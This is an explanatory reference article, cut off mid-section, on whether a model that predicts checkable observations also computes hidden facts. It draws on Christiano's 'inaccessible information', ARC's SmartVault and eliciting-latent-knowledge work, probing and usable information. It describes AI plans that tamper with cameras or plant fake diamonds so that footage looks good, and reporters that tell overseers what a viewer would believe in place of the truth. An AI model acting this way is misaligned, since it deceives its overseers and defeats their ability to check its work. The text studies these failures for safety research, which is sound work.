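# Whether predicting facts we can check and facts we cannot check takes the same computation inside a model

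## Facts a trainer can check and facts a trainer cannot

Paul Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* (2020) describes a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Anyone can test the model by comparing its predictions with what Alice says. A model that predicts her well may also contain a detailed representation of her thoughts, since what she thinks influences what she says. But Christiano points out that this does not give the model a way to answer "What is Alice thinking?" People can access the representation only indirectly, by asking the model what Alice would say in various circumstances and drawing their own conclusions.

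Christiano expected this situation to be fairly common. He wrote that predicting what people can check may take "almost all the same work" as predicting what they cannot, and that the missing part is a "last mile" that turns this work into a stated answer. Whether he was right depends on whether a network that learns only from checkable predictions also computes the hidden facts and, if it does, on how much work remains before it can state them. A further question is whether any training method would make it state them truthfully. These questions matter because people usually care more about the hidden fact than about its visible sign, and an AI system that chooses its actions by how the results will look may choose some that only look good.

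### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in data, such as the words Alice has spoken so far, and outputs a prediction. The developers choose an architecture, which fixes the form of the calculation, and a loss, which is a number measuring how bad the output is. They then run an optimisation algorithm, which adjusts the parameters θ to find a setting θ* where the loss L(θ*) is as low as the algorithm can get it. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

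Nobody writes a trained model's calculation by hand. Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, describes machine learning as search combined with evaluation, and calls this an odd way to design things. It is like a chopstick factory where one part makes chopsticks of all shapes and another part returns only a score for each. The method works because people can often recognise a good solution that they could not have designed. Since the scores are the only feedback, training can select only for what the evaluation measures.

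A network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, while the activations differ with every input. If a model represents Alice's current mood, the representation is somewhere in the activations, but it isn't labeled. An output head is the last piece of the network, which converts activations into the required output, such as a probability for each possible next word. One network can have several heads that take the same activations as input. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on less data and for a narrower purpose. For instance, developers might attach a new head to a finished model and fine-tune it to answer questions.

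Training data rarely determine which computation a network ends up performing. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mention a model that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". On data from before 2022, this model has the same loss as one that is right every year, but they expect realistic training methods to avoid it. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to find one solution rather than another when both fit the data equally well. This bias fairly clearly favors the correct model over the "banana" model, but it is much less clear whether it favors true answers or merely believable ones to questions nobody can check.

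### Accessible and inaccessible information

Christiano's definition allows a fact to become accessible in two ways, which he calls checking and transfer.

A fact is accessible if people can check it for themselves, given other accessible facts. They can check what Alice says by listening to her. They can also use randomised experiments to check statistically what she would do under some condition, provided that an experiment can create the condition. Some facts are easier to check than others, but Christiano sets this complication aside and asks only whether anyone can test the fact even once during training.

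Transfer happens when a model that learned to output one set of facts can also output others. Suppose developers train a model to forecast the next minute, hour and day. If the simplest model that does this is an accurate physical simulation, the same simulation can run for longer and forecast next month. Transfer counts only if the answers are right or at least give real evidence. A model that outputs 100 kilograms for the weight of Neptune does not make that weight accessible. Christiano thought this sort of transfer "kind of dicey" and did not know whether long-range forecasts are accessible. Others have doubted whether anyone could rely on answers obtained this way.

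Accessible information is then the smallest set of facts closed under checking and transfer. We build the set by starting with the facts people can check directly. We add whatever they can check with the help of those facts, then whatever the simplest model of all the facts so far also gets right, and repeat these steps until there is nothing new to add. All other facts are inaccessible. The definition needs the word "smallest" because the set of all facts is also closed under both operations, so without that word everything could count as accessible.

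A fact is verifiable if the trainers can compare its predicted value with reality at least once during training. It is unverifiable if they can neither check it nor obtain it by transfer. Some facts may fall between the two. For example, if training lasts a week, the trainers can't check a forecast for next month during training, but the model might still get it right by transfer.

Christiano lists ten pairs of questions to show the contrast. These are five of them, slightly reworded:

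| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What does my financial statement show? | How much money do I really have? |
| Am I coughing? | What is my immune system doing? |
| What is on my computer screen? | Has someone compromised my computer? |
| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Does this component have damage that is hard to see? |

In each of these pairs, the hidden fact influences the visible one, which is why a model that predicts the left-hand column might come to represent something in the right-hand one. A hidden variable, or latent variable, is a feature of the world that nobody observes but that influences what people do observe. The financial statement is perhaps the most instructive case. People can directly check what the statement will show, but they care about who effectively controls the account and what would happen if they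 tried to spend the money. The statement can be wrong about both, even though most people would say that they can check how much money they have.

A fact that a trainer cannot check may become checkable later. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet remained a hidden variable for them until September 1846, when Johann Galle observed it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Trainers can sometimes use better instruments to check more facts too, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that this will ever cover every fact of interest.

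Flint argues that training the model to describe the hidden fact, without using the instrument, fails because trainers cannot check the description. Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics, where people train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions and it predicts the planets accurately far into the future. The network has presumably discovered the laws of gravity in some sense, Flint argues, because they are the most compact way to make such predictions. Nobody can read the laws off millions or billions of weights, so the trainers ask for a description in words alongside the predictions. They cannot train for a correct description because they do not have the true laws to compare it with. If they reward descriptions that are short and sound plausible, they train the network to sound plausible, whether or not its descriptions are correct.

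Flint's presumption is open to question. Astronomers predicted the positions of planets for centuries with models that contained no law of gravity, so accurate prediction does not by itself prove that a network has found the hidden cause. But his point about the training signal does not depend on that presumption, because the trainers have nothing to grade the description against whether or not the network has discovered gravity.

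### The vault

Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and by December 2021 he had moved to the Alignment Research Center, or ARC (Filan, 2021). That month he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published the report on eliciting latent knowledge, which described the scenario that most later work uses.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from theft. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate all the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system relies on a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record if the system carried out those actions. People rate predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches many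 action sequences and picks one whose predicted video people should rate highly. Training the predictor requires only facts that people can check, because they can compare its predictions with the real footage once it arrives.

The difficulty comes from action sequences that are too complicated for a person to follow. One might end with a convincing fake on the pedestal. Another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. Both produce an excellent video, so a search that ranks plans by their videos would rank both highly. More cameras would help up to a point, and Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors. But they do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They also think it is an unstable situation to need ever more sensors to guard against the security system itself.

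If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, its computation must somehow have taken the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They admit that they have no formal definition of the word, but they give two informal criteria. Some feature of the model's computation should correlate robustly with the fact in question, and this correlation should be part of what causes the model to achieve a lower loss. Under these criteria, saying that a model "knows" a fact is a claim about its activations and loss, and doesn't require the model to have anything like awareness.

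They propose asking the predictor questions. They picture it as first figuring out what is going on and then extracting a video from the result, though they note that a real network need not divide into such parts. They add a second head, the reporter, which uses the same internal state to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answers "no" while the predicted video shows a diamond, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked. The two heads share the computation that figures out what is going on. Christiano's "last mile" is the additional computation the reporter needs to get from the internal state to an answer.

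People have to train the reporter, but they can only label cases they can check. The obvious method is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, including some clumsy tampering. They label these cases, fine-tune the reporter on them, and hope that its accuracy transfers to cases where a much stronger AI is in charge. The labels alone cannot rule out a reporter that merely gives the answer a person watching the video would believe, because such a reporter does just as well on the easy cases.

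### From an essay to a formal problem

Most of the discussion goes back to Christiano's 2020 essay and ARC's 2021 report. Christiano presented the essay as clarification and framing, and its definitions are informal. The report turned the topic into a research problem, which was to find a training strategy that gets a model to report what it knows, regardless of how training has shaped its internals. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), a paper on training language models under varying degrees of oversight, still describes its problem in the 2021 report's terms.

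In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues gave a formal treatment using causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what influences what, with special nodes for an agent's decisions and its training score. Their running example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and has to answer questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. Sunshine (Y) influences the measurements, so arrows run from Y to each of them, and the model may be able to infer Y from them. But the developers have no record of sunshine and cannot grade an answer about it against the truth, so the graph has no arrow from Y to the training score U. Alice's thoughts likewise have an arrow to her words but none to the loss.

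Friedl and colleagues' formal terms do not match Christiano's exactly. They call a variable latent for the developers if the developers do not directly observe it. Sunshine therefore stays latent even if a model trained on the other questions reports it correctly, whereas Christiano would then count it as accessible by transfer. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This makes the mathematics manageable, but it removes much of the difficulty in ARC's central problem, which is translating between two descriptions of the world that may not correspond.

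## The argument that both predictions share most of their computation

Christiano gave no proof that the two kinds of prediction take "almost all the same work", and the example of Alice carried most of the weight. In the vault report, Christiano and colleagues gave the idea a more definite form, with a reporter that shares the predictor's "figure out what's going on" computation. Getting from a model that forecasts videos to that arrangement takes four premises:

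1. Hidden variables cause the observations that the model has to forecast.
2. A model can forecast accurately across many situations only by inferring the values of those variables.
3. The inferred values are then present in the model's internal state.
4. Turning them into a stated answer takes a further computation, but a much smaller one.

If all four hold, a model that forecasts well already does the difficult part of the computation needed to answer questions about hidden facts. But some are less certain than others, and some can hold for one hidden fact and fail for another in the same vault.

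### Whether hidden facts cause what people observe

Most of Christiano's pairs fit the first premise. For instance, political alliances influence how senators vote. Two pairs fit less well. The first is "What will happen tomorrow?" and "What will happen in a year?" Next year's events do not cause tomorrow's. Both follow from the present state of the world, so a model that has inferred the present state has computed some but not all of what it needs for the longer forecast. The second pair is "Is this argument convincing?" and "Is this argument correct?" Correctness presumably makes an argument more convincing to a careful reader, but so do style and length, and a model might predict readers' verdicts quite well from those alone.

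In the vault, the diamond causes the picture of a diamond as long as the camera works. If a thief tampers with the camera, the tampering becomes the main reason the picture looks as it does. So the premise holds for the diamond when the camera works, but fails in the situation that worries the owner. In that situation, it still holds for the tampering.

### A vault calculation

The following example and its numbers are this reference's own. Suppose a plan tampers with the camera with probability 0.9. If it does, the camera always shows a diamond, and the diamond is really there with probability 0.05. If it does not, the diamond is there with probability 0.5 and the camera shows the truth. Then:

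- P(camera shows a diamond) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95
- P(diamond is there) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095
- P(diamond is there, given that picture) = 0.095 / 0.95 = 0.10

The last line is a simple division because the camera in this example shows a diamond whenever there is one. A search that ranks plans by their predicted pictures would rank this plan very highly, but an owner who could see the second line would reject it.

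The first line does not use the 0.05. If we replace that number with an unknown p, the forecast for the camera stays at 0.95, while the probability that the diamond is there becomes 0.9p + 0.05. A perfect forecast of the picture is therefore compatible with any probability from 0.05 to 0.95 that the diamond is there. A model trained only on pictures has the same loss whatever its estimate of p, and it need not estimate p at all. It might still have a good estimate, but only if some other part of its training data depended on p.

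This bears on whether the predictor "knows" these facts in Christiano and colleagues' sense. One of their signs of knowledge is, roughly, that different outputs would have scored well if the fact had been different. In this example, the tampering passes that test, but the diamond's presence after tampering does not. A reporter that got the diamond wrong would then be ignorant, which is not a problem ELK is meant to solve.

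The owner may not need to know the probability that the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues point out that people could avoid these plans just by knowing whether the video shows what is actually happening in the room. In this example, it is therefore better to ask about the camera than about the diamond. A question about the diamond is more likely to work if the plan swaps the diamond for a fake, because the model then has to follow the diamond's removal to predict the footage. Christiano and colleagues think it very likely that the model understands that the diamond is gone in that case.

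### Whether accurate forecasts require the inference

Tampering is a better candidate for shared computation because the 0.9 is used to calculate the forecast. But a model that had memorised "0.95" for this plan would output the right number without computing anything about tampering. So would a model that treated the camera as working and gave the diamond a 95% chance of staying where it was. One plan is too little evidence to distinguish these models from one that does compute something about tampering, which is why the second premise covers many situations.

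To see what variety adds, suppose there are 100 ways of interfering with the camera and 100 ways of guarding the diamond, which combine into 10,000 plans. Let t be the probability that a given method of interference succeeds, and q the probability that the diamond stays if the camera works. The camera shows an empty pedestal only if the tampering fails and the diamond is gone, so

P(camera shows an empty pedestal) = (1 − t)(1 − q).

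In the original plan this is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A model that memorises every forecast needs 10,000 numbers and cannot forecast a combination it has not seen. A model with one t for each method of interference and one q for each method of guarding needs 200 numbers and can forecast new combinations. Training methods that tend towards simple solutions should therefore favour the model that represents tampering. I think this is the best reason to believe the second premise, and it gets stronger as the situations become more varied.

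However, multiplying every (1 − t) by some constant and dividing every (1 − q) by the same constant changes none of the forecasts. The model could therefore represent which methods tamper more than others without representing the actual probability for any of them. Someone who knew that one method leaves the camera alone could set its t to zero, which would determine all the other values. The final step would then be small, because the reporter would need only that one additional fact.

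The second premise also depends on what people record. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. We can add this to the original example by supposing that the fake fails an hour later with probability 0.2, after which the camera shows the truth. If nobody moves the diamond in the meantime, the probability that the second picture shows a diamond is

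0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2p) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 + 0.18p,

or 0.779 when p is 0.05. Now p affects the loss, and training can push the model towards the right value. But if the fake fails only once in a thousand times, changing p from 0 to 1 changes the second forecast by less than 0.001. The better the tampering, the weaker the pressure on the model to work out what is behind it.

The same report describes a more careful robber, whose plan removes even that reason for a model to work out what happens to the diamond. He first tampers with the camera so that it will keep showing the diamond, leaves no clue that a person could notice, and steals the diamond only if he can do it undetected. Once he has tampered with the camera, what the owner will see is settled, even though it is still unclear whether the robber will steal anything. A model that only has to predict the footage could therefore do so without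 working out the rest of the robbery.

Christiano and colleagues themselves expect real predictors to be messy, with simple heuristics, correlations, and different kinds of models for different situations. For instance, if plans from a strong AI nearly always end with a picture of a diamond, a model could predict the picture from the style of the plan. They also describe an AI that makes long-term predictions from principles about memes and sociology that never refer to what any individual believes or prefers. One could translate these principles into predictions about individuals, but the AI would not need to do so to make its long-term predictions. They still think a messy predictor would probably use something like explicit inference about hidden causes as one of its strategies. That seems reasonable, but the model may not use that strategy for the particular fact someone wants to ask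 about.

### Planets without Newton

Flint assumes that a network trained on planetary positions has discovered the laws of gravity. This assumption depends on a strong version of the second premise, and a commenter on *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* called it unrealistic.

Some geometry supports the reader's point. Suppose the Earth and another planet move around the Sun in circles of radius r₁ and r₂, so that an arrow from the Sun to each of them turns at a steady rate. People on Earth see the planet in the direction given by the planet's arrow minus the Earth's. This difference is equivalent to one circular motion carried along on another, the construction that ancient astronomers used. It needs two rates of turning, two starting angles and the ratio r₂/r₁. It does not need masses or forces, and it does not settle whether the Sun or the Earth stands still. If both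 orbits were ten times as large and the rates of turning stayed the same, the planet would still appear in the same direction at every moment. Actual distance is therefore like p in the vault, because the forecasts never use it.

Real orbits are not exact circles, so the construction needs further corrections, but a network can make them without a law of gravity. The law implies that, for planets circling the same star, the square of the time a planet takes to orbit is proportional to the cube of the orbit's size, so a model with this rule needs one number fewer for each planet. This hardly helps with the handful of planets visible to the naked eye, but it would help a lot with thousands of bodies, some of them observed only a few times.

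Another reader suggested asking the network how far away the planets are and where they appear from different places. These questions would at least penalise a model that had only directions. Flint's imagined data seem a rather weak basis for his presumption, because they cover a few hundred days, during which Jupiter completes less than a tenth of its orbit. Experiments can test whether networks trained on orbits find the law anyway.

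### Whether the inferred values are inside the model

If the model does work out its forecast from the hidden causes, their values would seem to be somewhere in its activations. They are in the vault report's main test case, where Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net. This is a graph of variables connected by arrows, with a probability for each value of a variable given the values of the variables that point to it. The predictor sets the first part of the video and the planned actions to their actual values. It then computes a joint probability distribution over all the other variables and outputs the part that concerns the rest of the video. If it forecasts that the video will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must be represented somewhere in that distribution.

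That is true, but largely because the predictor is assumed to be a Bayes net. A Bayes net predictor computes a distribution over every variable in its graph, including any that make no difference to the video, so if the graph has a variable for the diamond, the predictor has a value for p too. Nothing comparable makes a trained network compute variables that its output does not depend on. Christiano and colleagues chose the Bayes net because it is simple to analyse. It suits their purpose, which is to find cases where a training method fails even though the model has the information, but it is weaker support for the claim that an ordinary network would have that information.

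Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes a similar assumption. It compares two worlds with identical predicted footage, one where the diamond is on the pedestal and one where it is not. A direct translator, a reporter that states what the predictor's internal state implies, answers "yes" for the first world and "no" for the second. It can do this only if the predictor's internal state differs between the two worlds.

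Developers could try to build the division into the network. The vault report describes one way to do so, using a variational autoencoder, a type of network that passes its forecast through a list of numbers z. One part predicts z from the earlier footage and the actions. A second part infers z from the same inputs plus the later footage, and a third predicts the later footage from z. The loss penalises disagreement between the first two parts and poor forecasts by the third. A reporter would then have a definite set of numbers to read. But neither penalty trains the network to record in z a fact that the later footage doesn't depend on, so the design doesn't solve the problem with p.

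Even when an observation depends on a hidden fact, a model may forecast the observation correctly without the fact appearing as a value anywhere in its calculation. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, we raise a smaller number a to the power n and divide the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For n = 15 and a = 2, the power is 32,768 and the remainder is 8, so 15 fails. This shows that 15 is not prime, but the calculation never produces its factors 3 and 5.

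Every prime passes for every choice of a, and so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561. Primes pass for a different reason, but the test gives the same result for both. Someone using this test to search for a large prime with some further property might find a Carmichael number instead if the property was rare among primes.

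The post compares passing the test to a forecast that sensors will show smiling people. A prime corresponds to people who really are happy, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Such a predictor would forecast the smiles correctly in both cases, but in some sense it "doesn't know" which case it is in, so no reporter could translate the answer from its internal state. The post still treats this as a danger, because a system that used such a predictor to choose its plans could end up tampering with sensors.

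It is not clear that real predictors can be like this. Better tests do separate the two kinds of number. The Rabin–Miller test looks at intermediate powers. When we divide by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, while 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so the square of 67 also leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have a square that does this, so 561 is not prime. This test takes little more arithmetic than the Fermat test. But people had the Fermat test for many years before they found the better ones in the 1970s, and there is no obvious automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the better ones.

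The Alignment Research Center had no example of a function that produces the same output through two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart. It still estimated only about a 20% chance that a formal version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The claim is hard to assess partly because nobody has defined "different mechanisms" precisely, so it is unclear what would count as a counterexample.

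### Whether stating the fact is a small further computation

Whether the fourth premise is true, that the two predictions take "almost all the same work", depends on how we measure work. If the vault predictor has computed the 0.9, calculating the diamond's probability takes very little more arithmetic, but it also requires the 0.05, which the predictor may lack. For Carmichael numbers, no information is missing, because n already determines whether it is prime, but someone has to find a different algorithm. In both cases the predictions could share almost all their arithmetic, but calling that "almost all the same work" would be misleading because it leaves out the missing number or algorithm.

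The final step may also be large. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit to how complicated the translation from the predictor's variables to human concepts could become as the predictor grows. In what they consider the worst cases, finding the human concept inside the model is more complicated than the original predictor. If that happened, the first three premises would hold, but the final step, which Christiano calls the "last mile", would take most of the computation. They don't claim this is typical, and they consider it plausible that future models will mostly use familiar concepts.

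*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* compares a model that answers truthfully with one that copies what a person would conclude from the observations, and finds that they "share most of their complexity". Because the shared computation can serve either model, it doesn't determine which answer comes out, even if the final step is small.

### Three situations with the same forecasts

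A model that forecasts correctly and does not tell anyone about a hidden fact may be in any of three situations.

The model may have computed the fact without reporting it. In the vault example, such a model would have separate values for t and q, and its estimate of t would rise and fall with the actual risk of tampering. Christiano's remark fits this case well because the reporter has something to translate. The remaining problems are finding it and making the reporter state it truthfully.

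The model may never have needed the fact to make its predictions, as with p in the vault or the actual distances of the planets. In that case, the reporter has nothing to translate. The trainers would have to add data that depend on the fact, such as footage from after the fake has failed, or the reporter would have to get the fact from another source. Whether the model needs a fact depends on everything it has to predict. A model that also had to predict police reports and insurance claims might need a good estimate of how often diamonds survive tampering, even if the camera never showed it.

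Or the model may have taken a shortcut. The fact does influence the observations, but the model forecasts them from something that usually accompanies the fact, such as the style of the plan. New situations in which the shortcut gives wrong forecasts may lead the model to infer the real cause, or just to find a better shortcut. The Fermat test is an extreme case because the shortcut also gives the right forecast for Carmichael numbers, so no amount of data on whether numbers pass would reveal that anything was missing.

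Scoring forecasts cannot distinguish the three situations, since the forecasts can be identical in all of them. Flint drew a similar conclusion in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*. He read Christiano's essay as a fairly general refutation of building AI by search alone, and argued that people have to look inside a model and understand how it works to find out whether it is honest. He also pointed out that engineers built airplanes, microwaves and ballpoint pens mostly by design rather than by search.

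Christiano agreed that design was a reason for hope, but said that in AI it was for now "badly outperformed by search". He preferred to prepare for a world that keeps using search, and to fall back on design if that looked hopeless. Another reader, who was studying an AI architecture with a hand-written learning algorithm, raised a difficulty that seems to me more serious. If people designed such a system, understood every part of it, and then had it read a book, what it learned from the book would again be the result of search rather than design. Flint accepted this. He expected even a well-designed system to use search to find explanations of its data, and he asked only that people use design as part of building the basic architecture.

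## What the missing final step consists of

If the vault predictor has stored a probability of tampering, a reporter only has to find that number and put it into words. If the predictor has only received data from which the probability could be inferred, the reporter has to infer it. "The model has the information" describes both cases, so it doesn't tell us how much of the final step is left.

### Five grades of having a fact

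A model can have a fact in at least five senses. The example in each row below satisfies every sense up to and including that row's, but not the next one.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. The fact follows from the input in principle | The input includes a robber's encrypted message, which the network never decrypts |
| 2. The network has computed the fact | The network works out whether the diamond is there, but stores the result in a code that a simple probe cannot read |
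| 3. A simple probe can read the fact | A probe can tell that glass is breaking, but developers have removed the head that forecast sound, and the video head ignores this value |
| 4. Later computation uses the fact | The predictor uses the probability of tampering to forecast the picture, but can output only pictures |
| 5. The model can state the fact | Someone asks about the camera, and the model answers that a thief has tampered with it |

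A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a given fact from another model's activations. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold.

The code in the second row could work like this. Let d be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it is not, and let u be 1 at night and 0 by day. The network computes d, but a later layer keeps only u and a number v, which is 1 if d and u are the same and 0 if they differ. The diamond is then there exactly when u = v. A linear probe of that layer can't recover d, because it gives each pair (u, v) a score w₁u + w₂v + c. The scores of the two pairs with u = v add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores of the two pairs with u ≠ v. The probe therefore can't put the first two above its threshold and the other two below it. Christiano and colleagues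 imagine a similar code, in which a reporter determines whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal.

A model can satisfy a later row without satisfying every earlier one. Later layers are not linear, so they could use d in this code even though a linear probe cannot read it. A model might also state a fact without having worked it out, because it is repeating a sentence from its training data.

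### Information that a reader can use

An encrypted message contains the original text in the sense that a reader with unlimited time could recover it. Shannon's information theory assumes such a reader. Its measure, mutual information, is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, however much computation that takes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that, by this measure, an intercepted message can reveal a great deal about an opponent's plans even if nobody can decrypt it.

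Mutual information cannot describe what a predictor has learned, because processing data never increases its mutual information with anything else (the data processing inequality). A trained network computes its activations from the raw footage and the plan, so by this measure they can contain no more information about the diamond than those inputs did, whatever the network has learned.

Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the readers. They choose a family V of allowed readers, each of which takes x and gives a probability for every possible value of y. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any reader in V can achieve, where the loss is −log of the probability it gave to the true value. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest average loss without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

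I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The family must also allow readers to ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals Shannon's measure.

In the example with u and v, suppose the diamond is equally likely to be present or absent, both by day and by night. Without any data, the uncertainty about d is 1 bit. An unrestricted reader can determine d from u and v, so the pair carries 1 bit of information about it. A reader who can only turn a linear score into a probability does best by always answering 50%, so the usable information for this reader is 0. If the next layer compares u with v and stores the result, the usable information rises to 1 bit. Computation can create usable information, as decryption does, and Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage of their definition.

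Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. Modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and Xu and colleagues note that predicting effects from their causes is usually easier than predicting causes from their effects. A model that can predict the picture that tampering will produce may still have difficulty inferring the tampering from the picture.

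*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures how much one source helps a reader beyond what another source provides. Taking the activations as the first source and the raw input as the second makes Christiano's claim about shared work fairly precise. The predictor has done part of the work of finding the hidden fact if a small reader can find it more accurately with the activations than with the raw input alone.

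Researchers can estimate usable information from samples, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. Each sample must include the true value of Y. Researchers can therefore measure how much the activations reveal about tampering in staged break-ins, but not in cases where nobody knows whether the camera was working.

### Whether a probe reads the fact or learns to compute it

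The result depends on which probes we allow to read the activations. If the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) raises the concern that a probe's accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model computed.

Their experiments used ELMo, an early language model, and probes that had to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it for every occurrence of that word. ELMo cannot have computed these labels, so a probe should get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

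A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, which had nothing to do with grammar. The difference, 26.0, is its selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units left accuracy on the real labels at 97.2% and lowered accuracy on the random ones to 80.6%. Within ELMo, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier for a probe to identify the word.

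The vault has an equivalent problem. If the activations reveal which of 100 methods of interference a plan uses, a probe can memorise the label for each one and appear to detect tampering. Trainers could give each method a random label and check whether the probe learns those labels just as well. They could also test the probe on a method left out of its training, where memorised labels would not help.

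Control tasks are better at catching a probe that memorises than one that computes. In ordinary text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a task is a poor match for language because the best model for it is a pure memoriser. A probe that was bad at memorising but good at working out grammar would look selective, even if it did all the grammar itself. The method can also be too harsh. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. One alternative is to count the probe's size along with its errors, as *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) does.

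A control is most useful when it matches the shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

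*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, seems to go too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. Suppose a probe for tampering detects only a style of plan that usually accompanies tampering. It would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would look selective without detecting tampering itself.

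### Translating into human variables

Suppose now that the activations do contain what the reporter needs, but in the predictor's own variables. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the predictor has a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position. A person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A direct translator would work as follows:

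1. The predictor infers its joint probability distribution, as before.
2. The reporter goes through the positions and finds those where the diamond may be.
3. It checks which of the person's options each of these positions falls under, and adds up the probabilities for each option.
4. It answers the question from the resulting variable, just as the person would.

The third step is simple for the vault, whose walls enclose a fixed set of positions. A robber's pack moves, so the reporter has to find the pack as well, and it needs the joint distribution of the diamond's and the pack's positions. If each is equally likely to be in either of two places, they might always be together or never together, and their separate probabilities would be the same in both cases.

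A room ten metres square and five metres high has 500 million positions one centimetre apart. Going through them all takes a long time, but the instructions for doing it fit on a few lines. A final step can therefore have a short description even if it takes a long time to run, and the length of the description is mainly what makes a translation hard to find.

That can happen when there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor represents the world in variables that do not match human concepts. If its variables represent atoms, none of them has the value "diamond", and the reporter has to identify a diamond as carbon atoms that each have four neighbours in a particular arrangement. If they represent fields, the reporter has to find the atoms first. Christiano and colleagues use this kind of example because it is simple, but they do not think such a deep physical mismatch is very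 likely. They worry far more about messy mismatches, where the predictor's variables correspond to nothing a person would recognise as a concept.

Some questions can't be answered from a description of the present alone. Suppose someone asks an AI that thinks in constantly changing fields whether a chair is the one they were sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI ought to say yes. If someone has secretly swapped it for an identical one, the arrangement of atoms may be practically the same, but "yes" would be wrong. The translation must therefore use the predictor's account of the intervening minute to explain why the chair still looks the same.

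Human concepts can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma causes the flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, they would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern that these people call miasma. They would not want it to say so if a terrorist had poisoned the guests one by one. They regard where to draw the line between such cases as a philosophical question, and would not count a mistake about miasma as a serious failure.

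### The Game of Life

Christiano described the mapping problem formally in a 2021 post on mismatched world models. A person's world model has a set S of possible histories, a probability for each, and a rule O that gives what the person would observe in each history. The AI has its own set S′ and its own rule O′, but the observations are of the same kind, such as videos. The intended reporter needs a map c, which turns the AI's description s′ into a human description s. An indirect map would instead use O′ to work out what the camera would show and then infer what a person would believe after seeing it:

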